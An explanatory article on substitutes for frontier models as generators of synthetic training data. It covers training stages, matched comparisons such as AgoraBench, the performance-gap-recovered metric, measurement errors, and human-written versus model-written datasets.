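# Substitutes for frontier models as generators of synthetic training data

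## What a training-data generator does and what can replace it

Language models learn from examples, and developers increasingly use other language models to write those examples. The person, program or model that produces the examples is the generator, and the model that learns from them is the student. A model acting as the generator is also called a teacher, and training a student on another model's outputs is called distillation. For the hardest material, developers have often used frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. These are usually closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and sells access through its own service. When a frontier model is off limits or too expensive, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run under a stated licence. People, programs or the student itself can also generate the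 examples.

How well a substitute performs depends on what the frontier model was used for, which varies by training stage.

### Where generated data enters training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and released all the training data with them. Synthetic text for pretraining comes mainly from rewriting, in which a model turns a web page into a list of questions and answers, a table or a word problem. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, built a 486-billion-token dataset this way and found that generators above about one billion parameters brought little or no further benefit. The models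 they trained on synthetic data had at most 6.2 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to large ones. But it makes sense if the page supplies the facts and the generator only has to change their form. Specialised synthetic text can make a large difference. In one trial that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mentions, adding synthetic legal datasets to the pretraining of a smaller model raised its average on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter phase, called midtraining, on selected material that already includes instructions and worked reasoning.

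The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses to imitate. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that the model learns at this stage to reason, follow instructions, format responses and use the chat template properly. For the Olmo 3 models that reason before answering, the SFT set held about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. The generator influences the student most directly during SFT, because the student learns to reproduce its responses token by token. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats SFT on a large teacher's traces as a practical way to teach reasoning to models of around 32 billion parameters, but grants that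 reinforcement learning often does better.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer by, for example, running a unit test or comparing it with a known result. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the progress on hard reasoning tasks to verifiers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run that used both, with 16 attempts per problem. At this stage, an outside generator mostly supplies problems, reference answers and tests, either before or during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026)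 describes methods for finding what the model still gets wrong and writing new problems that target it.

The stages supply data to one another. The Solar Open developers added successful attempts from early RL runs to the SFT data. NVIDIA had teacher models solve validated questions again and used the results for SFT or RL, depending on measured difficulty.

### The four jobs of a generator

Across these stages, a generator may write prompts, responses or the reasoning traces that lead to the responses, or it may judge and filter text from another source. A developer can give each job to a different source. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and system reports, treats the source of the prompts, the author of the traces and the reward or verifier as separate layers, because a gain that appears to come from the training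 algorithm may have come from any of them.

Olmo 3 shows how far the division of labour can go. The table lists some of the data that Ettinger and colleagues describe. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are closed models from OpenAI, while QwQ-32B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight models from China.

| Part of the training data | Source of the prompts | Writer of responses and traces | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
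| Midtraining puzzles | Programs | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Python programs |
| SFT, Python problems | Existing datasets | QwQ-32B | Test cases written by GPT-4.1 |
| SFT, precise instructions | Existing datasets with added constraints | QwQ-32B | A verifier for each constraint |
| SFT, chat | Mostly people's messages to chatbots | DeepSeek R1 | Rule-based and topic filters |
| RL, mathematics | Public problem collections | The student | Comparison with a reference answer |
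| RL, open-ended chat | Existing chat datasets | The student | Qwen3 32B as judge |

If OpenAI's models had been unavailable for these six parts, the team would have needed another source of traces for the puzzles and of test cases for the Python problems. The other four parts would have stayed the same.

A model that generates good data for one job can be mediocre at another. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had six models each produce 10,000 examples per setting and trained the same small student, Llama 3.1 8B, on each set. GPT-4o was best at inventing new problems together with their responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at improving existing examples. The stronger problem-solver did not always produce the better data. When the job was to invent coding problems, data from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the student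 55.7% of the improvement that Meta's own post-training had achieved, while data from the 405-billion-parameter version gave it 12.6%. All six models are now old and their ranking is of little use, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to be equally good at every job.

Judging is sometimes the easiest job to do without a frontier model, since it may not need a model at all. Li and colleagues distinguish tasks that a program can check, tasks that can be checked from the final state of an environment (such as a repository that now passes its tests), and tasks that require judgment. Medical advice falls in the last group. The choice of judge matters for these tasks because the student may learn the judge's preferences along with the task. The judge can still be an open-weight model. The reward model listed in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has Qwen3 in its name, after Alibaba's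 open-weight model family.

Whether a developer can replace the frontier model therefore depends on the output, and a substitute may work for the tests but not for the traces.

### One problem, five sources

Take a short exercise: what is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5?

Asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, a person might write two lines: "7 leaves remainder 2, and 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1." This solution is correct and easy to follow, but it leaves out the search that led to the fourth power, and each new example takes more of a person's time.

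Programmatic generation makes problems with code and no language model. For example, a program can fill in the numbers in the template "Find the remainder when *a* to the power *b* is divided by *m*" and compute the answer directly. One problem might use 3⁵⁰ and 7, which gives a remainder of 2. The program can produce a million such problems overnight with practically no errors, but they are all variations on one idea. Each has a prompt and a reliable answer, but no explanation unless the programmer writes a template for that too.

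An open-weight reasoning model would produce a trace that includes its search for the answer. The model might try the first few powers, find that the remainders repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 3, 1, work out where the hundredth power falls, recheck the result and answer 1. The trace could run to several hundred words, and the developer can keep all of it, but it can contain mistakes.

The student can generate its own training data. For example, the developer might draw eight attempts from it, keep the three that reach the correct answer, 1, and discard the rest. This is called rejection sampling. A student can also write the prompts, as in Self-Instruct. However, a problem the student never solves yields no training data, and checking only the final answer lets some bad reasoning through. This exercise is prone to the second problem because there are only five possible remainders, so a blind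 guess has a one-in-five chance of entering the training data.

A closed frontier model would return the answer with a summary of its reasoning, such as "powers of 7 repeat every four steps modulo 5, and 100 is a multiple of 4". The provider usually doesn't release the full reasoning.

The sources hardly differ in quality on an exercise this easy, so a developer would pick the cheapest. If few people and no open-weight model can solve a problem, the program may still be able to check an answer, but somebody has to write the solution.

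### Open-weight and closed access

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model as often as they like, without asking its developer. They can see everything it writes, including its reasoning traces, and the probability it assigned to each token. Some training methods need those probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how its developer trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them into a single student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the text, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. In practice, this method requires teacher models that the developer can run itself.

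The developer of a closed model decides where it runs, and customers get only what the service returns. Companies that offer reasoning models typically obscure the full reasoning from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developer doesn't face these limits, and Anthropic uses its closed model Claude to construct many kinds of synthetic training data for later versions. These include conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses, according to the trade publication Enterprise AI World.

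A closed provider can forbid a use in its terms or close an account, and its model may also decline a particular request. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict the training of competing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation. The developer of an open-weight model mostly has to restrict uses through the licence at release. The model may decline requests too, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain it or use another one.

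Licences still limit which models can be used as generators. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an NVIDIA dataset that Qwen and DeepSeek models helped to write. It notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset takes on requirements from both developers' licences. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a mathematics dataset that Llama models had rewritten, but found its licence too restrictive and redid the rewriting with Qwen3. In short trial runs, the original dataset raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 16.0 points, and the replacement raised it by 18.5. The replacement was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator, but the switch did not reduce the gain on MATH.

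Terms of use are harder to enforce once the text has left the service. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments into industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on them. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models. Some open-weight substitutes may therefore already have capabilities learned from closed models' outputs, which providers cannot remove by refusing such use now.

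### What a refusal changes

Replaceability matters because it determines how much a refusal can achieve. If a model or its provider declines to supply data for a training run, the developer will usually turn to the next best source. The effect of the refusal is therefore the difference in scores, on the same tests and at the same budget, between a student model trained with the refused data and one trained with the best substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40 before fine-tuning, 60 after fine-tuning on a frontier model's data and 57 after fine-tuning on the best mixture of other sources. The frontier data adds 20 points, but refusing to supply it lowers the final score by only 3. The best substitute depends on what the particular developer can get, so a company that has no expert writers and interprets open-weight licences strictly stands to lose more than 3 points.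 It also depends on who else refuses. If a single closed provider declines, the best substitute may well be a rival's frontier model, and the effect could be close to zero. If all closed providers decline together, the developer has to rely on people, programs, open-weight models and the student's own work.

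## Measuring how much quality a substitute loses

A developer who can no longer use a frontier model to generate training data can measure the drop in test scores most cleanly with a matched comparison, in which only the generator changes. The developer fine-tunes two copies of one base model in the same way, one on the frontier model's examples and the other on the substitute's, with the same prompts and the same number of examples. Both copies are then given the same tests. Any difference in score that is too large for chance must come from the generator.

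Comparisons between generators are rarely fully matched. If the generators also write the prompts, the prompts will differ, and the experimenter can only fix the seed examples and instructions. Equal numbers of examples can also contain unequal amounts of text, since a reasoning model may write thousands of words where another model writes fifty. Even a matched comparison, which isolates what the generator contributes, can differ from the quality lost by switching, because someone who switches to a cheaper generator can spend the savings on more examples.

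### Performance gap recovered

Six points may be a lot on one test and very little on another. Kim and colleagues therefore express a student's improvement as performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − base) / (reference − base) × 100

Here "base" is the score before fine-tuning, and "reference" is the score of a well-trained model that started from the same base model, such as the chat version its developer released.

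Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model scores 30 and the reference model 60. A student taught by a frontier model scores 48, so it has gained 18 of the 30 points and its PGR is 60%. A student taught by the substitute scores 42, which is a gain of 12 points and a PGR of 40%. The substitute has lost 6 of the frontier model's 18 points, or one third of the gain. In general:

share of the frontier gain lost = 1 − (substitute's PGR / frontier model's PGR)

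The reference score cancels out of this fraction. If the reference model had scored 90, the two PGRs would have been 30% and 20%, and the loss would still be one third. But the choice of reference does matter when comparing PGRs from different studies.

A PGR of zero means that fine-tuning did not change the student's score. A negative PGR means that the score fell: a score of 27 in the example would give −10%. A PGR above 100% means that the student beat the reference model, as it would with a score of 63 (110%). This can happen when the training data concentrates on what the test covers. A PGR above 100% doesn't mean that the student has caught up with its teacher, because the formula doesn't include the teacher's score.

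PGR becomes erratic when the reference and base scores are close together. If they are 60 and 58, a one-point change in the score of the model trained on the substitute's data moves PGR by 50 percentage points. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise and label news articles. It measures that model with a similar ratio, which uses the teacher's own score in place of the reference score. Because such a ratio can be erratic, the paper reports the raw differences next to every ratio.

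### AgoraBench

Kim and colleagues published AgoraBench, the comparison of six generators from the previous section, in December 2024 and scored the generators by PGR. The generators are old, but the design is still a good model for a matched comparison. Its nine settings combine three subjects (mathematics, coding and following instructions) with three jobs (inventing new problems with responses, responding to given prompts, and improving existing examples). The student was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 examples at a time. The reference was Meta's instruction-tuned version, whose post-training reportedly used more than ten million examples. The researchers did not filter the generators' output before training on it.

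The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens read and written, each generator's own average score on the six tests, and the PGR in percent.

| Generator | Price (read / written) | Own score | New problems | Responses | Improvements | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.50 / 10.00 | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 / 15.00 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
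| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 / 0.60 | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.055 / 0.055 | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 / 0.40 | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.79 / 1.79 | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |

On these averages, replacing GPT-4o with the best open-weight model would have lost 46% of the gain. That model was also the smallest and cheapest.

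The loss varied widely by subject. The best closed generator beat the best Llama in all nine settings, but in coding the Llama recovered between 80% and 96% as much as the closed generator. In instruction following it recovered about a sixth as much, whichever job the generators were doing. In mathematics it recovered about half as much for new problems, two thirds as much for responses and nothing for improvements. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have rejected open-weight coding data that was nearly as good.

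Some of the gap in instruction following may come from how the tests are scored. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge open-ended answers, by default one from the GPT-4 family, which could favour models trained on GPT-4o's data. But Claude isn't in that family, and the instruction-following examples it generated from scratch still gave a PGR of 40.1%, against 7.4% for the best Llama model.

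Coding also produced the oddest reversals. For new problems, GPT-4o had the highest PGR at 73.6%, followed by the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 58.7%, just ahead of the smallest Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 23.4%, although it is much better at programming than either Llama. For improving snippets of one to three lines from Stack Overflow, GPT-4o's data gave −8.8% and the smallest Llama's gave 15.4%. The negative value means that fine-tuning on GPT-4o's data did worse than giving the base model a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers supplied those examples because the base model could not do the tasks without them, but the fine-tuned students were tested without them.

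Kim and colleagues tested whether models that solve problems better also generate more useful training data. Their regressions either explained less than a tenth of the variation in usefulness or were not statistically significant. Measurements of the data itself, such as response quality, instruction difficulty and the probability the base model assigned to the text, together explained about a third. Leaderboard scores are therefore not a reliable way to choose a generator, and inspecting a sample of its data gives only limited guidance.

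The Llama generators belong to the same model family as the student and the reference, and the 8-billion-parameter generator is the reference model. A student may learn more easily from text generated by a model in its own family, so the Llamas might have done worse with a student from another family. Even the reference model's own outputs recovered, on average, only 15.9% of the gap between the base and the reference, which shows how small a training set of 10,000 examples is.

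More examples could make up for a weaker generator. In a follow-up, 50,000 invented examples from GPT-4o-mini beat 10,000 from GPT-4o in mathematics and instruction following, at less than a third of the cost. The smallest Llama did the same in coding. For a developer with a fixed budget, this result may be more useful than the matched comparison.

### What later comparisons have found

Much newer models also show only a weak link between a teacher's ability and its usefulness. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) had three large models answer the same questions about long documents, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on each set of answers. The main test, CL-bench, measures whether a model can apply what a document says, and an answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist. The student scored 13.7 before training.

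| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after SFT | Student after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | not reported |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, though by a very small margin. The best student came from the teacher in its own model family, a complication also present in AgoraBench.

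The last column matters more for replaceability. After SFT, the student taught by GLM-5.2 had gained a third less than the one taught by Qwen. After a further stage of reinforcement learning on the same prompts, that gap had almost disappeared. A large gap remained on CL-bench Life, a related test further from the training data. The student started at 8.4 and reached 9.1 with GLM-5.2 as its teacher and 13.8 with Qwen, so GLM-5.2 produced only about an eighth of Qwen's gain. Measuring straight after SFT would therefore have overstated the final loss on the training task, and testing only that task after RL would have missed the loss on CL-bench Life.

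A weaker teacher's mistakes are one obvious reason for a loss of quality. To exclude them, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, had nine teachers, including a GPT-5 chat model, answer three sets of mathematics questions and kept only the questions that all nine got right. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's answers. More accurate teachers still did not consistently produce more accurate students, so correct answers evidently differ in how well a particular student learns from them. But the filter removed the questions on which a strong teacher is most useful, and in the most affected set it kept only 11,258 of 39,315 questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence only about questions that every available teacher can answer.

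Other work does find that stronger teachers help. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the teacher's answers in the student's prompts during RL. A student with 0.8 billion parameters gained 4.4, 5.1 and 7.3 points with teachers of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a 2-billion-parameter student gained 2.8, 3.1 and 4.3 with the same teachers. *ForkLeft* (2026) distills ordinary models, which write one token at a time, into diffusion models, which can fill in several at once. Its 8-billion-parameter student gained a mean of 1.50 points with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3.22 with a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

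Those teachers were all Alibaba's Qwen models, and those in the RL experiment came from a single generation. Keeping to one family removes many differences in style and training, so differences in ability should be easier to see. But the shared family can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models in AgoraBench also came from one family, and the largest did worst on average. Neither of the newer studies used plain SFT on a teacher's text, and the training method may matter as much as the family.

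The training stage can also reverse the ranking of teachers. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports that pretraining went better with the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 as teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that in pretraining with large token budgets, teachers of the student's own size beat larger ones. Both pretraining results concern distillation, so they don't carry over directly to a developer who is buying demonstrations for SFT.

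By the time of AgoraBench, another comparison had already found that GPT-4 was a poor teacher and named the pattern the Larger Models' Paradox. Researchers still disagree about which model is the best reasoning teacher. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a score for matching teachers to a student, which a developer can use to narrow the choice before paying for full training runs. On average, choosing a teacher by this score produced a student within 1.04% of the best result available from the teacher families tested, while other scores fell short by at least 3%.

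### When human raters miss the loss

All of these results depend on the tests, and an early experiment on imitating ChatGPT shows that a plausible test can be badly misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online or collected for research. About 70 crowd workers then compared an imitating model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

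The results were very different on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad conversations. ChatGPT scored 31, so the model recovered −45% of the gap between its original score and ChatGPT's. The researchers also found no improvement on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, or on HumanEval's programming problems, and adding more conversations didn't help.

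The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained one 81%, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One sample answer about a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong, which a rater without the relevant knowledge could easily miss. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

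Narrow data worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. Broad chat data taught style, while targeted data taught the targeted task, so the results are more specific than the general failure of imitation for which the study is often remembered. Its students were also weak by current standards, and it tried only simple fine-tuning. Its lesson for measurement is less dated, since the raters' judgments alone would have suggested that the imitation model was about as good as ChatGPT.

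### Errors that distort the measured loss

| Error | Effect on the measured loss | Sign in a results table |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours long answers | Hides the loss if the substitute writes more, exaggerates it if the frontier model does | Judged scores rise with answer length while tests with fixed answers barely move |
| Unequal data volumes | Favours the source with more examples | Example or token counts differ between rows, or are missing |
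| A student too small to use better data | Hides the loss | All generators give similar scores, and a larger student separates them |
| Saturated or contaminated tests | Usually hides the loss | Scores crowd near the maximum, or fall sharply on a fresh version of the test |
| Single training runs | Can push it either way | One number per generator, with no spread |
| A recipe tuned for one generator | Favours that generator | Every row uses prompts or settings developed with the same model |

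A judge related to the generator can also inflate the student's score, as *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes. A ranking that changes when an unrelated model does the judging is a sign of this problem. Judges can also go wrong when they see only part of a text. When Chaganti's judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, his student appeared to invent far more than it did. Most of the apparent invention disappeared once the judges had the full text.

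Comparing teachers on different amounts of data can hide a real difference between them. In the AllSpark experiment, the student reached 20.2 with 1,000 examples from the best teacher, and 19.7 and 19.8 with the full sets of nearly 10,000 from the other two. Comparing only these results would have made the three teachers look equally good.

Differences between teachers can show up even in a small student. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, moving from the smallest teacher to the largest added 2.9 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter student and 1.5 for the larger one. Repeating a comparison with a second, larger student would test whether the small one hides differences between teachers, but Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to do this.

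Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a student can score well from memory regardless of its teacher's quality. The AllSpark Team checked for a related problem in its source documents. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document. After the team changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model scored almost zero. The same method works on a test. If two students score alike on the original but differently on a rewritten version, the original did not reveal the loss in quality.

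Training each student only once is probably the easiest error to overlook, because the resulting table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. Chaganti trained his student three times on identical data, changing only the random seed. Its average accuracy at labelling articles was 64.5%, 54.6% and 46.9%. The base model scored 47.9% and the teacher 67.7%, so the student closed 84%, 34% or −5% of the gap, depending on the seed. His student was tiny and larger ones may vary less, but AgoraBench used a single seed, so its smaller differences deserve little weight. A small test adds further uncertainty. On 200 questions, the six-point difference in the worked example would have a standard error of about five points if each student's result were independent. On 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

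In AgoraBench, the gap between generators depended partly on how carefully the prompts had been tuned. Kim and colleagues spent more than two hours refining the instructions for the generators, then tried a version that a colleague had written in under ten minutes. For new problems, GPT-4o-mini's average PGR fell from 25.3% to 22.3%, while the smallest Llama's fell from 22.8% to 16.3%, widening the gap between them from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who puts a substitute into a pipeline built around a frontier model may see a similar loss, and a few hours of work on the prompts may recover some of it.

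## Data written by people

Human-written data needs no language model, so a developer can still get it if every model provider refuses to serve them. OpenAI relied on it when it first trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Generating text with a model has since become far cheaper than paying people to write it, and on several tasks a student model learns more from model-written answers than from human-written ones. People are still better at supplying the questions.

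### From recruitment to revision

The first step is to find writers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They chose people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates recognised harmful text. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that searches the web before answering, mentions a paid trial of a few hours, after which the researchers checked each candidate's work by hand.

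Writers also need instructions, which shape the style the student will imitate. The WebGPT contractors received a video and a detailed document. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, asked for polite, concise and friendly replies.

In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) broke each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others replied as the assistant or as the user. Several people could answer the same message, so a conversation could branch into a tree. Other volunteers flagged spam, rated quality and ranked replies to the same message, and writers earned extra points for replies that ranked well.

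Reviewers often disagree. The WebGPT researchers compared about 100 pairs of answers themselves and agreed with the contractors 74% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time.

A team can also revise the data it has collected. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) had volunteers write out solutions to 50 mathematics problems. The solutions then went through three more versions as the team formed new ideas about what a student model needs.

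### The early datasets

The InstructGPT demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote the first prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the older models. Later prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, then had contractors rank model outputs and used the rankings for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a finished model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

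Those results reflect the combined effect of the demonstrations and the rankings. Another comparison better isolates the effect of the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of existing academic datasets. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one trained on the demonstrations. The academic collections were mostly tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

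In March and April 2023, employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a set of more than 15,000 prompts and responses in eight categories. Databricks told them to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia. Close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries took part, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Chief executive Ali Ghodsi admitted that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians among them. Databricks acknowledged that the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the data lacked some abilities of the first Dolly model, such as writing a well-formatted letter.

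OpenAssistant collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several models on them. Falcon-40B, an open-weight model, rose from 72.3 to 74.0 on a set of standard language tests and was rated 1,192 for chat quality, above ChatGPT's 1,110. But it solved only 9% of HumanEval's programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 72%. The models that imitated ChatGPT also gave pleasing answers but had weak abilities, so the problem isn't specific to machine-written data.

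### How far a thousand examples can go

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples are enough for fine-tuning. They trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples. They wrote only 200 of the answers themselves, and took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum and 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. Much of the human work therefore went into selection. For instance, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

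Human raters judged LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by GPT-3.5. Careful selection of the data seems to have helped. In a side experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.

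Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in. If this held for every task, the choice of generator for SFT would hardly matter, because a few weeks of careful human work could replace any frontier model.

Later work supports the hypothesis for style and contradicts it for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compares two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's examples and the other on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. The first scored 14.7% on GSM8K's test questions and the second scored 46.5%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training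 set of 7,500.

The same experiment shows how LIMA's success could mislead. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time, although most of them were wrong. All three researchers did the work at Scale AI, which supplies human-written data and has an interest in showing that more data helps, but GSM8K's fixed answers leave little room for a biased score.

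*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of the dispute to undefined terms and proposes a measure based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. On this account, much of the ability is already in the pretrained model, but a handful of examples may not be enough to bring it out.

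### Human and model answers to the same questions

LIMA's win over Alpaca may not be due to human writing, because the two datasets also had different prompts and very different sizes. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, made a much closer comparison. They took questions from five datasets with human-written answers and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then trained two small chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on each set of answers. They used 1,000 questions per dataset for mathematics and common sense, and a few hundred or fewer for the two programming datasets.

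The table gives each student's percentage of correct answers on the task it had trained on.

| Task | Student | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | Mistral | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | Llama 2 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
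| Common sense (ECQA) | Mistral | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | Llama 2 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Mistral | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama 2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | Mistral | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | Llama 2 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

The models' answers did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and the one loss was by a single programming problem. Ren and colleagues write that the gain in mathematics often exceeded ten points, but on the trained task it was that large only for Mistral on GSM8K.

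Mistral scored 41.3 on GSM8K before training. Training on human answers added 2.1 points and training on GPT-4's added 18.4, so switching to human answers would have lost 89% of the gain. The switch would have lost 82% of the gain in algebra but only 19% in common sense.

Human answers could also damage other skills. Training Mistral on human-written algebra solutions lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3 to 26.4, while training it on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised the score to 55.3.

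### Why model text may be easier to learn from

Ren and colleagues suggest that the students learned more from the models' answers because they found the text more predictable. They measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 2 means the student model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Answers by GPT-4 and Claude had clearly lower perplexity than the human answers for both student models.

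Extra detail alone does not explain the gain, although models tend to explain more than people do. In the algebra set, GPT-4's answers were about twice as long as the human ones. To test the effect of detail, the researchers had GPT-4 expand the human GSM8K solutions into detailed steps. The expanded solutions averaged 315 tokens, against 180 for GPT-4's own answers, but Mistral scored 50.6 when trained on them and 59.7 when trained on GPT-4's own answers.

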